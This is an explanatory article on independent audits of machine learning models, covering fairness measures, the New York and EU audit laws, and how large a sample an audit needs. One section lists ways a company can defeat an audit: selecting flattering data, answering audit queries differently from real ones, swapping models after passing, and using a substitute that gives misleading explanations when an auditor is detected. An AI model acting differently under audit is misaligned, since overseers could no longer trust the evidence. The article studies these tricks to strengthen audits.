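# Auditing machine learning models for regulators: what an audit can guarantee and how it can be defeated

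## How an audit of a deployed model works

A machine learning model is a program that a company builds by fitting it to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Banks use such models to judge loan applications, and online platforms use them to decide which posts to remove. In an audit of a deployed model, meaning one already in use, someone who did not build the model checks whether it does what a law, a standard or the company's own promises require.

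*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as any "independent assessment of an identified audit target" that evaluates the target against stated expectations and has accountability as an explicit or implicit goal. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) applies the same definition to software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples.

An audit's assessor must be independent of the team that engineered the system, so a second team inside the same company can qualify. The target must be a concrete system, preferably one in real use. Training a toy model and measuring its bias is therefore not an audit, although a widely used open-source component can stand in for a commercial product built on it. The expectations against which the system is assessed can range from a list of ethical principles to a numerical threshold. Accountability means that the result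 should inform a consequential judgement about the system. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* stresses this condition because a badly designed audit can lend credibility to a defective system, which critics call audit washing.

### The parties

For example, a lender might use a model to approve or refuse applications based on income, credit score and employment history. The law forbids the lender to disadvantage one of two groups of applicants, and someone has to check whether it does.

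*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes three parties to such an audit. The company, here the lender, holds the model and the complete records. It discloses only part of those records, and it is liable both for an unfair model and for a disclosure that prevents a proper evaluation. The auditor, an outside party, computes the required measures from the disclosed records and reports whether the model complies. The third party oversees both and is either a supervisory authority, such as the ACPR, which supervises French banks, or a court-appointed expert. It can demand the full dataset, recompute the measure and check whether the auditor saw a representative sample, meaning one whose distribution differs only by chance from that of the cases the model handles.

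*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the supervisory authority and instead counts the users as the third party. Its auditor may be a state regulator, a consulting firm or a group of users, so in practice one public body may be both auditor and authority. Distinguishing the two roles still helps, because a party that sees only the disclosed data cannot detect some kinds of cheating.

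### From a complaint to a verdict

An audit usually starts before anyone examines the model. Godinot, in *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, a doctoral thesis on audits of deceptive companies, calls this phase reconnaissance. The auditor gathers complaints, incident reports and news coverage and looks for signs that one group fares worse. Suppose applicants from group B complain that the lender turns them down too often. The auditor has to turn the complaint into a question with a numerical answer by choosing a rule and a measure.

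Two measures recur throughout the research. Write h(x) = 1 if the model approves application x and h(x) = 0 if it refuses. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates:

gap = P(h(x) = 1 | group A) − P(h(x) = 1 | group B)

Some authors keep the sign, which shows which group does better, and others take the absolute value. The disparate impact ratio divides the lower approval rate by the higher one, so it runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal rates.

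Suppose the auditor examines 500 applicants from each group, and the model approves 300 from group A and 150 from group B. The approval rates are 300/500 = 0.60 and 150/500 = 0.30. The gap is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, and the ratio is 0.30/0.60 = 0.50.

The same lender can pass on one measure and fail on the other. If it approved 10% of one group and 5% of the other, the gap would shrink to 0.05 while the ratio stayed at 0.50. The lender would then pass a rule that allows gaps of up to 0.05 but fail one that requires a ratio of at least 0.8.

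Neither measure takes account of whether the applicants would have repaid. Equalized odds, a third measure, does so by comparing approval rates among people with the same true outcome. This is hard for a lender to apply because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Godinot also notes that the main families of fairness measure exclude one another, so a company that satisfies one can expect to fail another. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called it discriminatory because it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often, and its maker replied that it was fair by other measures.

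Once the measure is fixed, the auditor needs an audit set, a finite set of cases on which to examine the model's answers. The probabilities in the formula refer to everyone the lender judges. Nobody can query the model about all of them, so the auditor estimates the rates from the audit set, with some sampling error. An auditor may record the experience of willing users, invent applicants and submit them as if they were real, or adapt a public dataset. In the arrangement that Lafargue and colleagues study, the company supplies the cases. Whatever the source, someone has to check whether the cases resemble the applications the lender actually receives.

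Next the auditor collects the model's answers, either by sending one query at a time through the same website or programming interface that customers use, or by handing the company all the queries in a single batch. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that the batch is riskier because the company sees every question before it has to answer any. Querying one at a time also lets the auditor choose each new question based on the previous answers. Either way, the audit is hard to keep secret because, according to the same paper, current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify the company in advance.

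*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) defines the pass rule as |gap| ≤ ε, where ε is a tolerance chosen beforehand. With ε = 0.05, the lender fails by a wide margin. It also fails a ratio rule with the common threshold of 0.8. If approvals in group A stayed at 300, the lender would need to approve 240 people in group B to reach 0.8, which is 90 more than it does now. The gap would then be 0.12, still too large to pass the first rule.

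### Where the threshold comes from

The 0.8 figure comes from American employment law. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as a sign of adverse impact in hiring and other employee selection. According to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, approved a final rule in December 2026 that rescinds the guidelines containing this rule.

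The law is even less settled for American lenders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026, to remove the "effects test", which allowed a claim of discrimination to rest on unequal results (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). In October, two organisations sued over the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

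So 0.8 is best read here as a convention of the research literature. An auditor of a real lender would have to take both the measure and the threshold from the applicable local law, contract or policy, and state them and their source in the report. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell what "passed" means.

The last step in Birhane and colleagues' scheme is reporting, which includes getting the findings to the people who can act on them (the company, regulators and the public). Godinot adds a monitoring phase, in which the auditor checks that the company has fixed the problems the audit found and that neither the model nor its users have changed so much that the result no longer applies.

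### Why so much of the theory concerns fairness

Auditors examine more than fairness. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also lists ethics, transparency, accountability, security and performance. An auditor of the lender's model might measure accuracy (how often its repayment predictions are right), robustness (whether a trivial change to an application reverses the decision) or privacy (whether an outsider could recover facts about past borrowers from the model's answers). Safety audits examine whether a system can cause harm, and some researchers have recently tested whether an auditor can tell when a language model is lying. Some audits involve no queries. Birhane and colleagues include one that studied child welfare algorithms through workshops with front-line staff and affected families.

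Most of the formal results concern group fairness in yes/no classifiers, and mainly the demographic parity gap, in large part because it is convenient to measure. An auditor can estimate the gap from only the model's decisions and each person's group, without knowing the right answer to any application or seeing inside the model. Privacy is much harder to check from outside because it depends on how the company trained the model, and Godinot argues that auditing it takes full access to the training process. Godinot and colleagues say that their protocol also works for other models and measures, and that they present it for demographic parity in yes/no classifiers for simplicity.

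There is also a legal reason to use a measure based only on outcomes, at least in the United States. Lafargue and colleagues cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court held that a hiring process can be unlawful because of its unequal results even if the employer never used the protected attribute.

This concentration probably skews the findings somewhat. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call demographic parity the easiest fairness measure to manipulate because it ignores whether decisions are correct. A company can add approvals to its answers to the auditor regardless of who deserves them. Findings about how much unfairness a company can hide under this measure may therefore overstate how much it could hide under a stricter one.

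### Who audits, and what they can see

Auditors differ in their relationship to the company. In an internal audit, the company examines itself, using staff who did not build the model. In a commissioned audit, the company hires an outside firm under a contract that sets the scope. A fully independent auditor has no such contract. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) classes regulators, journalists and non-profit groups as fully independent if the company did not hire them.

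Auditor labels differ between papers. Cen and Alur call an outside firm hired by the company an "external" auditor and reserve "third-party" for auditors the company does not hire. Birhane and colleagues would call the same firm "internal" because they use that term for any auditor with a contract. They write that contracted auditors have some formal standing, but the company often selects and pays them. Independent auditors can choose targets according to the public's concerns, but they struggle to obtain information and risk retaliation after publishing.

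An auditor's level of access is separate from its independence. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs, such as a loan application, and see outputs, such as "approve" or "refuse". With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect or run the model's internals, such as its weights, the numbers set by training that determine every answer. Grey-box access is a loose term for the many levels in between. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) arranges these levels as a ladder. The lowest rung gives the auditor only the decision. The next adds the raw score behind it, which would show whether a refused applicant missed the lender's cut-off narrowly or by a wide margin. Higher rungs add the model's intermediate calculations layer by layer, starting with those nearest the output.

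Godinot's thesis also distinguishes what information an auditor may see from how the auditor gets it. An auditor given a log of past applications and decisions has the same type of information as one who can submit new applications, but only the second can change one detail of a refused application and see whether the decision changes. Companies and auditors disagree about how much access an audit needs.

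### Where a company can falsify the evidence

Everything so far assumes that the lender cooperates honestly. A dishonest one can interfere at several points.

- **Data.** A company that supplies the audit set can select cases on which its model looks fair, and Lafargue and colleagues show how it can do so while keeping the selection close to the real distribution.
- **Answers.** The company can recognise the auditor's queries and return decisions that its customers would never receive, and by the calculation of Godinot and colleagues two altered answers out of 400 can be enough to hide a disparity of 0.01.
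- **Later changes to the model.** After passing, the company can deploy a different model that agrees with the old one on every audited case, which in a twelve-person example from Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, doubles the gap from 1/3 to 2/3.
- **Explanations.** Where the auditor relies on stated reasons for decisions, the company can supply misleading ones, and the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack in which a harmless substitute model generates them whenever the system detects an auditor.

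## Why regulators require outside audits, and what those laws have produced

All of these tricks work because the company knows more about its model than outsiders do, which is also the main reason to require an outside audit. A refused loan applicant sees one decision and cannot tell from it whether the model treats her group worse, and a regulator that waits for complaints knows little more. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing: First Steps Towards the Effective Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe a hypothetical insurer whose customers complain of high premiums. By submitting test applications, an auditor finds that people in certain parts of town pay more. The auditor needs access to the insurer's systems to learn that the model relies on old accident records from a time when many young drivers lived there.

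The insurer could run such tests itself, but it has reasons not to test thoroughly. Fixing any problem it finds costs money, and the results may become evidence in a lawsuit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) cites research in other fields on "deliberate ignorance", in which managers who face legal risk decide that preventing a study is safer than learning its results. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which independent third parties tended to produce better audits than internal teams or contracted assessors.

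Supporters of outside audits also argue that publicly reporting a problem gets it fixed. One of the two best-known audits of this kind supports that claim much more strongly than the other.

### COMPAS and Gender Shades

In 2016 four ProPublica reporters published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They used a public-records request to obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They had no contract with Northpointe, which made COMPAS, and no access to the model. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

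Northpointe replied that its scores meant the same thing for both groups, and both sides' figures were correct. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk went on to reoffend.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, and 500 people in A and 400 in B will reoffend. In group A the program flags 300 future reoffenders and 200 people who will not reoffend. In group B it flags 240 and 160. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, since 60% of flagged people reoffend (300 of 500, and 240 of 400). The program also catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group. Yet among people who will not reoffend, it wrongly flags 40% in group A (200 of 500) and only 27% in group B (160 of 600). *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that if two groups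 reoffend at different rates, an imperfect predictor whose flags are equally reliable for both cannot also be equally likely in both groups to flag people who will not reoffend and to miss people who will. In the Broward County data the recorded reoffending rates were about 51% and 39%.

No law or contract had specified which of these measures COMPAS had to satisfy. ProPublica's audit therefore started a debate about what fairness means. That debate has been very productive for researchers, but Northpointe never accepted that anything needed fixing.

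In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No program got more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men wrong, but the worst got more than a third of the darker-skinned women wrong. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with two more companies that the first audit had not named, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

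| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved a great deal, while the two unnamed ones had error rates in 2018 similar to the named companies' initial rates. This is decent evidence that publicity worked, but it was not an experiment, and a company could have tuned its program to the photographs, which were the same both times. The companies also had good reason to fix the errors, since nobody defended them and correcting them made for a better product. An employer whose hiring tool rejects too many Black applicants is in a more awkward position, because publishing the number may help someone sue.

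### The case against

Companies' first objection is cost. When New York City drafted the audit law discussed below, hiring platforms and software vendors called it too broad and too onerous, according to Groves and colleagues. Auditors told the researchers that clients often began by asking whether an audit was worth the money.

More seriously, a weak audit may do harm by reassuring people. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks and protect AI companies more than the public.

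Auditors also depend on their clients, and the best evidence of how this affects audits comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on this arrangement. For a randomly chosen set of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and sent other people to re-measure some of the readings. Auditors chosen by the plants routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants they audited began to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from payment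 alone, but it gives good reason to worry about companies picking their own auditors.

Algorithm auditors mostly lack the agreed standards and supervisory body that financial auditors have. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes compliance audits as lacking defined norms and standard practices, and Birhane and colleagues call the field "muddled and imprecise". Farley and Lansang accept much of this criticism and propose that governments mandate audits, set the standards, and oversee both the auditors and the companies.

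### What New York City asks of employers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. Wright and colleagues describe the law as the first in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

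The required calculation is the disparate impact ratio, extended from two groups to many. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. The auditor does this for the sexes, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. The calculation is not required for age or disability.

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide how high a score is enough. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. This rate is easy to compute but may not reflect who gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the two groups' scoring rates is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20,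 and 16 of those are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, count this mismatch between the metric and actual use among the law's main defects.

The employer is responsible for the audit, although the tool's vendor may commission one and share it with customers. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Anyone who meets these conditions can do the audit. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states that the agency does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

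The data come from the companies too. An auditor must normally use historical data, which are records of the tool's real decisions. These records can be pooled from many employers, and an employer may then rely on the result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum for the contribution, and the other employers may have been hiring for quite different jobs. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The agency has not defined what counts as significant or what test data must look like. An employer may also restrict the records to a particular period or region, and the agency advises only that the audit should state the reason. Cen and Alur add that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

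Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on its website. The summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the rate and ratio for each group, and the number of people left out because their sex or race was unknown. It must stay up for six months after the employer last uses the tool.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so no audit result counts as a fail, and the agency's guidance confirms that an employer need not act on a bad one. A worked example in the city's rules is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", on which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The law lets an employer use such a tool once it has published that figure and notified the applicants, though other laws may forbid it. The agency refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights, and a completed audit does not protect the employer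 against them. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* discusses the audit law alongside an amendment to the state's human rights law, which requires an employer to show that a practice with unequal results serves a business necessity that no less discriminatory practice could serve.

### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues tried to find out by acting like job seekers. In October and November 2023 they sent 155 student investigators to the websites of 391 employers, drawn at random from a list of mostly companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer to look for an audit report and for the notice that tells applicants about the tool. The researchers then checked everything the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what they had missed.

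The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted a report. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both documents. The students found the search frustrating, and only 31% of the documents they found that looked like audit reports turned out to be audit reports. Companies had mixed the reports with privacy notices, diversity statements and financial audits.

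The study cannot show that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" a decision. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. So two employers can use the same software, and only the one that relies on it more needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or has chosen not to publish its audit.

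Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues blamed this loophole on lobbying by vendors and large employers, who wanted a narrow definition. Civil society groups had asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" wording for this reason.

Some employers appear to hide bad results. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves's team that, in their experience, many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, for reasons nobody outside the company knows. This evidence fits well with companies selecting what to publish, though, as Wright and colleagues concede, it does not prove that they do.

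Employers do have a financial incentive to ignore the law. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts separately, so a year of violations costs at most about $547,500. A discrimination suit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would greatly help the plaintiff. The risk under federal law has probably shrunk now that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has voted to rescind the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule. The city's audit formula still applies because it is part of the city's own rules.

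### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, because a report often covers several tools or positions. Of these audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This seems to conflict with what Wright and colleagues found because the two figures count different things. One low ratio is enough to put a whole audit into the 53%, and a report in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios on average.

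Low ratios often concern very small groups. In the other worked example in the city's rules, a tool screens 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. Only one ratio in the three tables is below 0.8, which is 0.789 for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules allow an auditor to leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These women make up 0.7%, so the auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.8 but would still have to publish their number and selection rate. The exemption has a sound statistical reason, but it means that audits provide the least information about the smallest groups. In the reports studied by Wright and colleagues, auditors used it to omit 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

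Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several they outnumbered those who had. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could shift the results. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are unknown, then the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

s / (n + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

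The lower end assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected every one. The upper end assumes that it selected them all. In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and another 250 applicants were of unknown race or sex. The selection rate for Black applicants could be anything from 170/640 = 0.27 to 420/640 = 0.66. Dividing by the rate of 0.52 for white applicants gives a ratio between 0.51 and 1.27, compared with 0.84 in the published table.

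This method puts the lower end below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios in the real audits. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is deliberately extreme. If the unknown applicants instead had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure would be 28%. Even then, many of the published passes under the four-fifths rule are uncertain.

Some audits contain hardly any evidence. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another report used test data that gave every group the same selection rate, so neither could show how the tool treats people. When a report pooled records from several employers, readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. Several companies' reports on the same vendor's tools contained identical results.

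The reports also left out things the law requires. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer began using the tool. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor follows the city's definition and divides by the highest rate. Companies often replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same address, and the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend that such laws require employers to file every audit in a public archive, which would also make it harder to withdraw an embarrassing one.

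Companies still advertised the results, giving the false reassurance that critics had warned about. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" its standards even when most applicants' race or sex was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

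### Choosing and paying the auditor

Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on these audits. Most supported the law's aim but thought the law worked badly. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out wrong but has to be made before there can be better ones.

The auditors disagreed about whether an independent auditor may also advise the client. Some thought the auditor must only assess. Others saw no conflict in selling advice, training or software alongside the audit, and a few said this paid better than the audit itself. American law strictly limits that combination for financial auditors. Many of the auditors interviewed already had a relationship with the companies they audited, and two worried about how the fee affects their independence. Some employers did early audits in-house, arguing that another department counted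 as independent, which is hard to reconcile with the city's rule against auditors who work for the employer.

Auditors struggled to get data, partly because the law puts the duty on the employer, while the vendor often holds the records and has no obligation to share them. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data. Some clients had never recorded their applicants' race or sex. The city forbids auditors to guess these details, but interviewees said that some auditors inferred them from names anyway, and in one case a client assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women because that is the split in the national population.

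An auditor who wanted to please the client could easily skew the results. The same interviewee said that the guidance hardly covers sampling, so a dishonest auditor could very easily pick out records that would give "stellar results", though the interviewee added that the firm would never do so. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the auditing firm Eticas, also list the reliability of the data among the challenges of building software for these audits in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. These auditors earn their living from the law, but they share its critics' concerns about the data.

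Groves and colleagues recommend that future laws put duties on vendors as well as employers, define independence, and create a body to oversee auditors, like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. They also see some benefit in the present law. Several interviewees said it gave companies a reason to adopt wider responsible-AI practices, and one said it had got clients thinking about the subject. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but chooses not to use them for jobs in New York.

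### Enforcement in New York

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection acts on complaints, which suits this law poorly because applicants can rarely see violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, gives the main findings. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and identified at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

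The Comptroller said the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, including staff training and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Gerchick and colleagues, writing before the review, knew of no enforcement action.

New York's experience is therefore weak evidence against outside audits in general, but much stronger evidence against the version the city tried. In that version, the employer decides whether the law applies, chooses the auditor and supplies the data, and almost nobody checked.

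### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) defines more firmly who must comply. It requires outside audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission names the services that qualify, so a company cannot decide for itself that it is exempt. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the yearly audits began in 2024.

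An auditor under the Act checks whether the company has met each of its duties, whereas New York's audits compute a ratio. For example, the auditor checks whether the company assessed the risks that its service poses to elections or to children and took reasonable steps against them, and whether it keeps a searchable archive of the advertisements it shows. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor must recommend changes, and the company has a month to report what it has done about them or to justify doing something else. The company must publish the audit report and its response, but may remove confidential information first.

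The company still selects and pays the auditor, but the Act bans some of the arrangements that troubled people in New York. The auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company must also give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. Management consultancies have entered this market, and Groves and colleagues note that none was doing audits under Local Law 144 at the time of their study.

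A positive opinion is one firm's judgement that the company did what the Act requires. It does not bind the Commission, which can run its own investigation and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The judgement also depends heavily on how the auditor interprets words like "reasonable". Since the company writes the risk assessment that the auditor examines, an audit can confirm that a process exists without showing that users are any safer.

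Independent researchers could help fill that gap, and the Act gives them rights to data for studying these risks. Platforms must let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data, such as posts and view counts, and since October 2025 researchers vetted by national regulators can apply for internal data as well. But that same month the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers' access, keeping a deficient advertising archive and using a misleading verification badge.

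### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires a company that develops a high-risk system to carry out a "conformity assessment" before selling it. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The type of system determines who does the checking, and most high-risk systems will not go through an independent audit, although people often describe the Act as requiring one.

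- **Credit scoring, hiring, education, policing and most other listed uses.** The developer assesses itself. It checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as documented.
- **Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces.** The developer may assess itself if it has fully applied official European technical standards. Otherwise it needs a "notified body", an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.
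- **AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.** The assessment follows the existing procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When the Commission proposed the delay, it pointed out that the technical standards were not ready.

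The lender from the first section belongs to the self-assessing group. If it built its own model, it would check the model itself, sign a declaration that the model conforms, and put the EU's CE mark on it. The Act requires developers to examine their data for possible bias but sets no numerical threshold such as 0.8, so the lender would choose the fairness measure and decide how large a gap to accept. Signing the declaration makes the lender legally responsible for the claim. Public authorities can later demand the documentation, the training data and, in some circumstances, the source code, and can order the lender to correct or withdraw a system that does not conform.

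Companies also have some say over whether their systems count as high-risk. A developer may conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasons. This resembles the New York loophole, except that the exemption is never available for systems that profile individuals, which include most credit scoring and a lot of hiring software.

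Where the Act does require a notified body, the developer normally chooses and pays it. But the notified body must satisfy a public authority that it is competent and independent, which Local Law 144 does not require of auditors. For some biometric systems used by police and immigration services, a public authority acts as the notified body.

A company that sells the same hiring tool in New York and the EU will face nearly opposite rules. In New York, its customers need an outside auditor, but no audit result bars them from using the tool. In the EU, the company will have to meet binding requirements from December 2027, but it can certify its own compliance.

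## What a passed audit proves when the company is honest

Suppose the lender does not cheat. It gives the auditor a random sample of real applications, runs the auditor's queries through the same model it uses for customers, and keeps that model after the audit. A pass can still be wrong, because the rule covers every decision the lender makes and the auditor has seen only some of them.

### How many applications the auditor needs

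The estimated gap varies from one random sample to the next. If the true approval rates are p_A and p_B and the auditor examines n people from each group, the typical size of this variation, the standard error, is

standard error = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n )

With approval rates near one half and 200 people per group, the standard error of the estimated gap in approval rates is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05. About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap, so the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus about 0.10.

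No result from 400 queries can show that the lender meets a tolerance of 0.05. Even if both groups in the sample have exactly the same approval rate, the confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.10 to 0.10, so the true gap could be twice what the rule allows.

A large breach is much easier to establish. The lender in the first section approved 60% of one group and 30% of the other, with 500 people in each. The standard error of that gap is 0.03, and the interval runs from 0.24 to 0.36, far above the tolerance. For a gap that big, about 60 people per group would usually be enough.

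The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many people. With 769 people per group, about 1,540 in all, the interval can fit inside ±0.05, but only if the gap in the sample is almost exactly zero. A compliant lender needs a larger sample to have a good chance of proving that it complies, especially if its true gap is close to the limit. The table gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance that the interval lies wholly within ±0.05.

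| True gap | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,100 |
| 0.02 | 4,400 |
| 0.03 | 9,800 |
| 0.04 | 39,000 |

A lender with a true gap of 0.04 obeys the rule, but proving it takes about 78,000 applications. These figures assume approval rates near one half, which require the most applications. A lender that approves about 90% of applicants would need a little over a third as many.

The disparate impact ratio, which is group B's approval rate divided by group A's, is harder to estimate when approvals are rare. If the lender approves half of each group, a sample of 200 people per group gives an interval of roughly 0.82 to 1.22 for the ratio, just above a threshold of 0.8. If the lender approves only 5% of each group, the same sample gives an interval of roughly 0.43 to 2.35, which is too wide to show whether the ratio meets the threshold. At that approval rate, the interval for the gap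 between the two groups' rates is about ±0.04, which fits within the tolerance. The amount of data an audit needs therefore depends on which measure the regulator chooses.

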